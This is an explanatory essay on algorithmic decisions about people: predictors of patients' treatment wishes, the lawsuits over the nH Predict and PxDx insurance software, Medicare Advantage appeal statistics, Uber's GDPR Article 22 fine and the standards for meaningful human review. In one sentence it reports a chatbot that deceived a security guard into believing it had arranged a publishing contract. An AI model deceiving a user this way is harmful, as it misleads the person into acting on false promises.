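This system has only been proposed, so its accuracy is unknown. In the kidney experiments, language models trained on people's own choices predicted their other choices no better than a simple decision tree did, which is a reason for caution. If a patient's emails don't mention ventilators, the model's prediction may also reflect priorities from its general training rather than hers. Researchers could test a predictor on people who can still speak, by comparing its guesses and their relatives' guesses with their real answers. But healthy people may misjudge what they would want when seriously ill, and nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction is right.

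Even if a system predicted patients' choices perfectly, people could still dispute whether using it respects patients' autonomy. Earp and colleagues think that predictions based on a patient's own history would reflect her values and reasons more directly than predictions based on similar people. Critics can reply that even if she gets the treatment she would have chosen, she hasn't chosen it herself. The same is true when relatives guess what she would want, yet people don't usually say that a daughter violates her mother's autonomy by guessing correctly.

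Jakob Mainz (2023) raised the possibility that people care about who decides as well as which treatment they get. A mother may want her daughter to decide even if software would predict the mother's wishes better. The obvious solution is to ask people while they are well. If a woman has agreed to a predictor, chosen which of her records it may use and said how much weight it should have, following it carries out her own decision. If she never agreed, its output is at most evidence about her wishes, and training it on her private emails would raise a further objection about the use of her data.

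### The appearance of choice

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that even a patient who can speak and accepts advice freely may have less control than she thinks. Ji borrows "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big decisions that change a person, are hard to undo and rule out a different life. A person opts when she faces such a decision as her own. She drifts when she takes small steps into a new life without noticing that she has committed herself, and she converts when something pushes her into new values without a real choice.

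Ji argues that AI can make drifting or converting feel like opting. A system presents some paths as realistic or efficient, and the person picks one and feels she has chosen freely. She loses the ability to form, question and revise her aims, which Ji calls "meta-capacity". Ruth might accept the first treatment on the list without ever asking what she wanted her remaining time for. Offering her ten treatments instead of two wouldn't help if the system had ranked them by the same unexamined aim.

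Most of Ji's examples come from outside medicine. In one, a chatbot convinced a security guard in China that it had arranged a publishing contract for his poems, and he prepared for a meeting that never took place. That looks like ordinary deception. A more relevant example is a student who chooses computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, just as AI is changing the jobs the degree leads to.

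Ji asks for systems that admit what they cannot predict, fit the circumstances of the people who use them, and help people return to options that bad advice closed off. Ji's argument is conceptual, with no data, and is easy to state in a form that nothing could refute. Asking patients whether they felt free won't test it, because the illusion is supposed to feel like freedom. Nor will asking about regret, since Ji accepts that people can be happy in a life they drifted into and unhappy in one they chose.

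A fair test would have to look at how people choose. Researchers could record what matters to patients before they see any advice, then randomly give some a ranked list from an AI system, some the same options unranked, and some a conversation with a doctor. Several results would support Ji:

- Patients with the AI ranking change their choice when researchers change the order of the list, even though the facts about each treatment stay the same.
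- Their choices fit their earlier statements less well than other patients' choices do, and they can't explain why their priorities changed.
- They are less able to name an alternative or say what would make them reconsider.
- Months later, they cope worse with a new decision that they have to make without the software.

The comparison with doctors matters because a doctor's advice also makes some options look more sensible than others. Ji expects the most harm to people with few trusted advisers and little room for mistakes, so the effects should be larger among patients who have nobody else to ask. The argument would be weaker, at least for medical advice, if patients who used the software made choices closer to their own values and handled the next decision just as well.

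## Medicare Advantage denials and the appeals few patients make

A patient who turns down a machine's advice can usually get the treatment she prefers if someone will pay for it. In the United States the payer is often a private insurer, and several families accuse insurers of letting software decide when to stop paying. Few patients use their right to appeal these decisions.

### Private plans and care after hospital

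Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. More than half of its members have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which Medicare pays a private insurer to cover them. According to the Medicare Rights Center, a patients' advocacy group, the insurer receives the same amount each month however much care a member uses. This rewards insurers for avoiding waste, but also for refusing care that people need.

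Plans limit spending through prior authorisation, which requires doctors to get the insurer's approval before providing certain services. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the health research organisation KFF reports that 99% of Medicare Advantage members need approval for at least some services. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires it much less often.

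Many of the disputes concern post-acute care, the care people need after leaving hospital. An 85-year-old woman with a broken hip who no longer needs a hospital bed but can't reach the bathroom alone might go to a skilled nursing facility for nursing and physiotherapy. People recovering from strokes may need a rehabilitation hospital, and those with several serious conditions a long-term care hospital. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023, $24,000 in a rehabilitation hospital and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital.

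### What nH Predict does

nH Predict is software from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. UnitedHealth is the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. As Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* summarises the families' complaint, nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients. It then estimates how long she will need care and gives a target date for her discharge.

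Such a forecast can help a family prepare for someone's return home, but it becomes dangerous if the insurer stops paying on the forecast date. In an invented example, ten similar patients need 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 17, 18, 20, 25 and 40 days of care. A model that predicts 18 days for each gets the average exactly right. But if payments stop after 18 days, three patients lose a total of 31 days of care.

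The records may also be a poor guide to need, because they show when earlier patients left, and some may have left because their insurer stopped paying. Using a patient's living situation raises a moral question. A man might manage at home sooner if his wife can look after him, but an insurer that counts on this is relying on her unpaid work.

The families allege that UnitedHealth disciplined or fired employees who deviated from the software's predictions, and told them not to share its reports with patients or doctors. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, says internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of their projected length. For a projected 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, employees could allow one patient a long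 stay, but other patients' stays would have to be shorter to offset it.

The companies deny that the software decides anything. A naviHealth spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the company didn't use the software for coverage decisions. Humana, another large insurer that faces a similar lawsuit, makes the same denial in its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025). The software could still have been the main influence even if a doctor signed every refusal, because the doctor may have mostly approved dates that other staff had taken from it.

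### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the complaint, he spent a month in a nursing facility before his doctor ordered physiotherapy. Two and a half weeks later, UnitedHealth decided he could safely go home, although his physiotherapist's notes described paralysed and weak muscles. The company rejected his appeal. He stayed for about another year, until he died, which cost his family about $150,000.

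The complaint also describes Dale Tetzloff, who was recovering from a stroke. UnitedHealth stopped paying after 20 days. He won another 20 days on appeal, but his doctor had recommended 100, and he paid about $70,000 over the next ten months.

The families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law displaced several of their state-law claims, but he allowed their claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth had said in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends more on who made the decisions than on whether those decisions were medically right.

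A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the nH Predict software works, how much money the company expected to save on post-acute care, and whether it designed the software to replace doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommend post-acute care. It doesn't have to disclose the software's code, rules or data. The families may therefore learn what managers wanted from the software but be unable to test how it treats different patients.

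The families want compensation for overpaid premiums, on the theory that members paid for a review process they didn't get. That theory could cover members whose claims UnitedHealth never refused. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The families objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had raised this defence more than a year after the deadline. The court allowed it anyway in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, and the company filed a *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later.

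The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. Those dates may have changed, since Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on 18 September. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage.

### Denial rates, and doctors who sign in a second

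In October 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee published *Refusal of Recovery*, an investigation of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The Minnesota court cited the report as evidence that the rate had more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

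The timing fits the families' account, but it doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increase. A denial rate includes refusals to admit patients, whereas the software estimates how long they will stay. UnitedHealth also gave the court evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals. Yet naviHealth refused 68% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals and 73% for long-term care hospitals in June 2024, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's. If UnitedHealth's evidence is right, something other than nH Predict led to those refusals, and banning the software would not have prevented them.

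Denial rates also depend on how often an insurer requires approval. In KFF's figures for all services in 2024, UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests, Humana 5.8% and Elevance, another large insurer, 4.2%. But UnitedHealth handled 1.0 requests per member, Humana 2.2 and Elevance 3.0, which works out to about 13 refusals per 100 members at each company. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for routine services that it nearly always approves.

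The insurer Cigna faces a lawsuit over a different system, PxDx, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it. Doctors then sign the refusals in batches. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that they had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI, and that it checks claims after treatment, so nobody misses care because of it. Patients whose claims are refused can still receive a bill. A *Scheduling Order* (2026) in the lawsuit gives the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask to represent other Cigna members.

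Human review is meaningful if the reviewer has the information, time and authority to change the outcome. Cigna's doctors had the authority, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Reading the file matters a great deal when it might contain a reason for an exception, and less when the claim breaks a clear rule that allows none.

### How a patient appeals

When a plan refuses to approve care in advance, the patient or her doctor can take these steps:

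1. Ask the plan to reconsider, within 65 days of the date on the notice. The plan has 30 days to answer, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm the patient. If it refused on medical grounds, a doctor who wasn't involved in the first decision must review it.
2. If the plan still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer under contract to Medicare, who normally has the same time limits.
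3. If the reviewer agrees with the plan, the patient has 60 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge. The disputed care must be worth at least about $200. The judge has no fixed deadline.
4. She then has 60 days to go to the Medicare Appeals Council, which has no fixed deadline either.
5. Finally, she has 60 days to go to a federal court, if the care is worth about $2,000 or more.

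Someone like Lokken, who is already in a nursing facility when the plan decides to stop paying, can use a faster appeal. The plan must warn him at least two days before his cover ends. He has until noon on the day before his cover ends to contact an independent review organisation, which usually decides by the last day of cover. If he loses, he can ask the organisation to reconsider, which can take another 14 days, and then appeal to a judge.

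A patient who stays in the facility during a second review has to pay for those days if he loses. Lokken's stay cost roughly $400 a day, so two more weeks would have added about $5,600.

### What reversal rates can tell us

KFF's analysis of insurers' reports provides the most recent figures for all services. The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) studied post-acute care separately in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Its sample of 19 companies covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

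| Type of request | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Rehabilitation hospital, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% |

Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's nursing facility refusals when patients appealed, and UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own.

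It is tempting to conclude that most refusals are wrong. Across all services, insurers refused about 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of these refusals and won about 380,000 of the appeals, which left some 3.6 million refusals that nobody challenged. If *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* the share of appeals they win, and *q* the share of the other refusals they would have won, then

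share of refusals that were wrong = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*q*

This counts every reversal as the correction of a wrong refusal. We know *a* and *r*, but not *q*, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong (*q*) | Share of all refusals that were wrong | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 80.7%, the same as for appeals | 81% | 3.3 million |
| 40% | 45% | 1.8 million |
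| 10% | 18% | 0.7 million |
| 0% | 9% | 0.4 million |

The first row is probably far too high, because doctors have little reason to spend time on an appeal they expect to lose. This is a version of the selective labels problem from the bail studies. But some strong cases also go unappealed because the patient is too ill or has nobody to help. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and they still won more than 80% of the time. The extra appeals therefore can't have been much weaker than the earlier ones.

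Reviewing a random sample of refusals avoids the problem. HHS OIG published such a review in 2022, using 250 refusals from one week in June 2019, and judged that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share held in 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 530,000 requests, which is serious but far fewer than 3.3 million. The sample covered all kinds of care, so the share could be higher for nursing facilities.

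A denial that is later reversed may still have been reasonable when it was made. KFF and AHIP, the insurers' association, both note that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor later supplied. KFF also suggests that insurers may reverse a denial to keep the case from going to the independent reviewer. A plan's public star rating suffers if the reviewer overrules it, but not if the plan reverses its own decision. Even so, when an insurer reverses almost every denial that patients appeal, either its first decisions are poor or it isn't willing to defend them. Meanwhile, patients wait five or six extra days for post-acute care, often in hospital.

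These figures are even weaker evidence about nH Predict. The families' claim that it has a "90% error rate" comes from the share of appealed refusals that insurers reversed, so it has the same selection problem. HHS OIG's 97% figure for naviHealth concerns admission to nursing facilities, whereas the Lokken case is about when to end a stay. Measuring how often the software's dates are wrong would require examining patients on those dates, including patients who never appealed.

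### Why few people appeal

People who need post-acute care are often old, in pain or recovering from a stroke, and they may have two days to appeal a denial. Many don't know how to appeal, according to a KFF survey that Sunknowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms* mentions. Others can't afford to stay in a facility while they wait for a decision. Winning may also extend coverage only briefly, as it did for Tetzloff, who got 20 more days.

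In a complaint quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*, the families say UnitedHealth counted on patients being too ill, too poor or too badly informed to appeal. They say about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. HHS OIG's figure for nursing facility denials is far higher, at 18%, but more than four in five of those denials still go unchallenged.

The families allege that staff weren't allowed to show patients the software's reports. Such secrecy would make an appeal harder to argue. A patient who thinks a doctor studied her case will probably argue about her medical progress. If she knew that her discharge date came from the average stay of similar people, she could point out how she differs from them, for example that she lives up three flights of stairs.

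Appeals also do little to discourage bad refusals. Out of every 100 nursing facility refusals, patients appeal about 18 and win about 17, so 83 stand. At $16,000 a stay, the insurer avoids paying up to $1.3 million, minus the cost of any cheaper care it covers instead. On the 17 it reverses, it mostly pays what it would have owed anyway. Even an insurer that didn't try to exploit this would learn little about its mistakes, because most of the people it wrongly refused would never appeal.

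Overriding a denial is easier to justify than moving a patient up the liver transplant list, because nobody else loses a nursing facility place when one patient wins an appeal. The cost falls on the insurer, and perhaps eventually on members and taxpayers. That is a good reason to make overrides depend less on patients filing appeals. Medicare could send every decision to end a stay to an independent reviewer unless the patient declines, or require plans to keep paying until the review is over.

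Insurers would object that some of those stays are unnecessary. AHIP points to wide variations in the cost and quality of post-acute care, and a nursing facility that charges by the day has a financial reason to recommend a longer stay. Automatic review would have to identify unnecessary stays, but an independent reviewer seems better placed to do that than either the facility or the insurer.

### Rules that require individual decisions

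A federal rule requires Medicare Advantage plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. It took effect for coverage in 2024, after UnitedHealth had stopped paying for Lokken's care. According to Medscape, the rule also bars plans from relying on an algorithm instead of the patient's circumstances, and requires a physician or other suitable professional to review denials made on medical grounds. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, said in February 2024 that a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay but can't end her coverage based on the prediction alone. In the example of the ten patients, the plan would have to assess the three who were still there on day 18 and keep paying for any who still qualified.

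The rule permits the use that the companies describe but not the one that the families allege. A regulator can tell which use occurred only by finding out how reviewers reached their decisions, which the families have been trying to do in court for nearly three years.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, applies a similar principle to state-regulated health insurers. Software may help review a request, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The decision must consider the patient's own medical history, not just data about groups. The Act would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. It also doesn't set a minimum time for a doctor's review.

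CMS decided in April 2025 not to adopt further rules on AI that it had proposed for Medicare Advantage. That summer, many insurers promised to improve prior authorisation voluntarily. Since January 2026, plans have had to answer ordinary requests within seven days instead of 14, and to give a specific reason when they refuse one.

The government is also extending prior authorisation to more of traditional Medicare. In January 2026 it began testing AI in six states to help review requests for services such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. The companies that run the reviews receive a share of the money they save Medicare, so they too have a reason to refuse.

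HHS OIG has recommended that CMS collect data on individual requests, including the type of care and the contractor that handled the request. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. It is, however, running a pilot to collect figures by plan and service, and expects to require them from all plans in 2027. In July 2026, two senators demanded records from the three largest insurers about their use of AI to refuse post-acute care, according to Becker's *UnitedHealth Group in the headlines* (2026).

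## Uber drivers and the European right not to be judged by software alone

American rules on human review in Medicare Advantage cover one kind of insurance. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, is much broader. It applies to any important decision about a person that software makes alone. Uber received the largest fine so far for breaking Article 22.

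### The €825 million fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers had lost their income through Uber from one moment to the next, and that the decisions should have been "looked at first by a human being" (quoted in PPC Land, 2026).

The case began when 171 French drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. In 2020 it complained on their behalf to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority led the investigation.

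Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software checked drivers for signs of fraud and low customer ratings. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the signs of fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. The software suspended flagged drivers' accounts, and drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. The Dutch regulator found that Uber had left these decisions to software and hadn't told drivers enough about them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

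Uber disputes the most serious finding, telling Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber says it stopped the practices years ago, and the Dutch authority agrees that the violations have ended.

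Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, but this overstates the amount per affected driver because the 126 cover only one year and one reason for losing an account. They exclude everyone whom the software suspended temporarily, and the authority hasn't published a total. Nor did the authority set the fine by counting drivers. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Uber was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. The authority imposed a little under half of that. Turnover is a sensible basis for deterring a very large company, though a court could still find the amount excessive for practices that ended years earlier.

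Uber has appealed the fine. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dated 8 October 2026, notes that there is no final court decision. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, an article by the law firm Mills & Reeve dated 4 November 2026, mentions the appeal but no ruling. The outcome is hard to predict. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

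Even if the fine stands, the money won't go to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

### Two employees who had to agree

Dutch courts had already examined how Uber's staff reviewed suspected fraud, in a case brought by drivers who had lost their accounts. Uber said that its software only detected possible fraud, that a specialised team then investigated, and that two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, according to the law firm De Clercq.

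The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023. According to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, the court found the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, even though Uber's employees had taken part.

Drivers for Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, had brought a similar case. Ola's software deducted money from drivers when it judged a ride invalid. In 2021 the district court ordered the company to tell drivers the main criteria behind these deductions and the role each played, so that they could check whether the decisions were correct and lawful. A post on EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, suggested that this was the first time a European court had recognised a right to such an explanation. Uber and Ola both argued on appeal that details of their fraud detection were trade secrets,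 but the appeal court rejected the argument.

The drivers still had to wait for their explanations after winning in court. In October 2023, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000. The case concerned two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. Uber also owed €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

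### What Article 22 requires

Karim, a hypothetical driver, works full time through a ride-hailing app in Lyon. Because 11 of his last 60 trips were much longer than the shortest route, the company's software classifies him as inflating fares and suspends him on a Friday evening. The trips were longer because the city had closed a bridge for repairs.

Article 22 gives Karim a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on him. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this as a ban that the company must obey even if no driver objects, although it sounds like an opt-out that he would have to request. That matters because nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask for a person to step in when software makes a decision about them, according to a survey by the Dutch authority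 that PPC Land describes. Medicare Advantage shows how little protection people get from a right that they have to exercise themselves.

The word "solely" limits the ban to decisions that software makes without real human involvement. The ban clearly covers Karim's suspension if it starts as soon as the software flags him, but not if an employee first studies his trips and concludes that he was cheating. The ban still applies if an employee confirms every flag without checking it, according to guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018. The guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

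An appeal on Monday would come too late, because Karim would already have lost a weekend's earnings to a decision made by software alone. Uber says that drivers could dispute their suspensions, and Mills & Reeve advise companies to keep a person available for anyone who thinks an automated result is unfair. Offering appeals doesn't give a company a lawful basis for automating the decision, though the advice is good for a company that already has one.

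A decision has a legal effect when it changes someone's rights or duties, for instance by ending a contract. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects include the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Permanently losing an account easily qualifies. Temporary suspensions are harder to judge, since a 20-minute lockout is a nuisance but a week-long one could leave Karim unable to pay his rent. The Dutch authority decided that Uber's temporary suspensions qualified because drivers couldn't earn money through the app while they lasted. The district court in the Ola case took a similarly broad view. According to EU Law Analysis, it considered the automatic deductions significant because they affected the drivers' rights under their agreement with Ola.

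### The three exceptions

A company may let software make such a decision alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- A European or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Karim's company would struggle to use any of these exceptions. He can't freely consent if he would lose his work by refusing. A law could authorise automatic suspensions for fraud, but the company would have to find one that covered ride-hailing. The contract exception is more promising, because a ride-hailing service can't tolerate drivers who overcharge its passengers. But regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly and reject the exception when a less intrusive method would work. If Uber's staff review every permanent deactivation, as Uber says in its defence, people can evidently do this kind of work, although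 reviewing every short suspension would take many more staff.

When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must offer three safeguards. Karim could give his side of the story, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. A person who reopened his file without hearing from him might never learn about the bridge, and listening to him would be of little use if that person couldn't restore his account. Stricter conditions apply if the software uses sensitive information, such as health records or the face scans that some apps use to check a driver's identity.

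In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the digital omnibus. According to PPC Land, the proposal would replace the individual right with a set of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would remove one of the main objections to suspending Karim automatically, although the company would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract.

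The proposal had not changed Article 22 when the Dutch authority announced the fine, and Mills & Reeve still described the existing rule in November 2026. A separate part of the package, which became law in July 2026, changed the dates in the EU's AI Act. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already adopted a looser version of Article 22.

### Scores that somebody else acts on

It can be hard to say who made a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. This problem arose in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and argued that the lender made the decision. But a lender may know only the score, so she might have had no way to find out how it was calculated.

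The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan to someone with a poor score. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* links Uber's fine to this ruling, because a company can't escape Article 22 just by calling its software an aid to human decisions.

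The court didn't say how much reliance is too much. Suppose Karim's company buys fraud scores from a supplier. The score probably counts as the decision if the company's staff suspend 98 of every 100 drivers who score above 80, but probably not if they read the trip records and suspend only 50. The bail judges overruled more than half of an algorithm's recommendations to detain, so by that standard its recommendations clearly wouldn't count as the decisions.

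But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that staff are relying on the score. If the score is very accurate, careful staff who investigate every case themselves will also agree with it nearly every time. To tell whether staff are relying on the score, a court would have to know what they do when it is wrong.

### Explaining a decision without publishing the formula

Karim can't contest a suspension effectively until he knows the reason for it. The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

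The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Handing over a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. A company could instead explain how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

Karim's company might tell him that the software flagged him because 11 of his 60 trips were at least 30% longer than the shortest route, and that it would not have flagged him for six or fewer. He could then check whether those 11 trips crossed the river. The web app that showed Sarah Meredith how her liver score worked took a similar approach.

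The drawback is that dishonest drivers would learn to stop at six detours. Companies therefore have a fair reason to keep some details secret, but they can also use secrecy to hide mistakes. The Court of Justice requires a company that claims a trade secret to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exempt all trade secrets. By comparison, the Wisconsin court that reviewed Eric Loomis's sentence allowed judges to use a secret risk score as long as they received a warning about it.

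The ruling leaves open how specific an explanation must be, and regulators and national courts are still working this out. According to PPC Land, a German court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it had calculated individual scores, and the Dutch authority began consulting on draft guidance in April 2026.

### When a human review is meaningful

Under draft guidance that the Dutch authority published in 2025, reviewers must have the information, time and power to change an outcome, and must use that power when a case calls for it. Mondaq reports that the authority applied this standard to Uber and found that any human review had not been effective enough to change the result.

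To judge Karim's case, the reviewer would need a map of his trips, a way to check for road closures, and his own explanation. She would also need enough time to consider them, and confidence that her manager wouldn't punish her for restoring too many accounts. Requiring two reviewers to agree, as Uber did, adds little if both have only the data the software used. They are likely to make the same mistake, as two medical AI systems trained on similar records would.

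It might seem easy to test reviewers by counting how often they disagree with the software, but that can mislead. Suppose the software suspends 1,000 drivers, of whom 900 cheated and 100 did nothing wrong. Here are three possible reviewers (the numbers are invented):

| Reviewer | Suspensions lifted | Honest drivers reinstated | Cheats reinstated | Honest drivers still suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
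| Confirms every suspension | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Lifts one in ten at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Checks the trips | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |

The second and third reviewers disagree with the software equally often, but only the third gives honest drivers much protection. A company could test for this by adding files it knows are wrong to each reviewer's queue and counting how many she catches. The computer fault in Allegheny County accidentally tested its child-protection screeners in much the same way.

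### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks laws rely too much on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. They typically let an agency use risky software as long as a person stays involved. But research suggests that people are mostly bad at overseeing software, accepting wrong outputs, rejecting right ones and often failing to notice bias. Green concludes that these policies provide little protection, make faulty systems look legitimate, and let agencies and software companies blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistakes.

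The Dutch authority could fine Uber without proving that it had suspended a single honest driver, because the offence was leaving the decision to software. If Uber had paid someone to glance at each account the software flagged, honest drivers might have lost their accounts just as often, but the company would have had a better defence. The fine gives other companies a stronger reason to hire reviewers than to make their fraud detection more accurate.

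One reply is that people are better at some kinds of oversight than others. The child-protection screeners, who had information that their software lacked, were better at spotting its mistakes than most bail judges were. A reviewer who hears about the closed bridge also has information that the software lacks. This supports the part of Article 22 that lets people give their side, and suggests that reviewers should hear from the driver before the suspension starts.

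Another reply is that a human decision can have value even when it is no more accurate, as Susienka argues about prison sentences. But this only works if the reviewer can change the decision. Otherwise, the company can say it listened to Karim even though the person he spoke to had no power to help him.

Green proposes making institutions justify a system before they use it, rather than removing the human and leaving the software in charge. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after a democratic process approved it.

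If a similar rule applied to Karim's company, it would have to investigate a sample of flagged drivers and report how many were honest. It would also have to explain why it needs to suspend drivers before asking them what happened. If one in ten was honest, as in the table, the regulator might let the software withhold a disputed fare but not close an account. Article 22 doesn't require anyone to look for such milder options.

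Green's proposal would be harder to apply to companies than to governments, because voters can't replace Uber's managers. The people who want a system would also write the case for it, and they could choose evidence that favors it. The GDPR already requires companies to assess the risks of this kind of processing in advance, but they do the assessments themselves and don't have to publish them.

People who approve a system in advance also can't foresee every circumstance, such as a closed bridge. Advance approval works best against faults that affect whole groups, such as the five-year cap in the liver score, while individual review suits unusual facts about one person. Green's criticism is therefore a weak reason to drop human reviewers, though it is a good reason not to rely on them alone.

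### New rules for platforms and high-risk AI

The EU's Platform Work Directive combines parts of both approaches. It covers people who work through apps such as Uber's, and its rules on software apply to them whether or not they are employees. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Article 22's three exceptions don't apply, so a company couldn't justify suspending Karim automatically by pointing to his contract or consent. It would have to give him written reasons no later than the day the suspension took effect. If he asked for a review, the company would have to reply within two weeks. If it had violated his rights, it would have to correct the decision or compensate him.

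The directive also requires platforms to employ enough reviewers, train them and give them authority to override the software, and it forbids platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for using that authority. If the families suing UnitedHealth are right, naviHealth's staff lacked this protection. At least every two years, platforms must also involve workers' representatives in evaluating how their automated systems affect workers. That is closer to Green's idea, although the evaluation doesn't have to come before the system is in use, and the representatives can't veto it.

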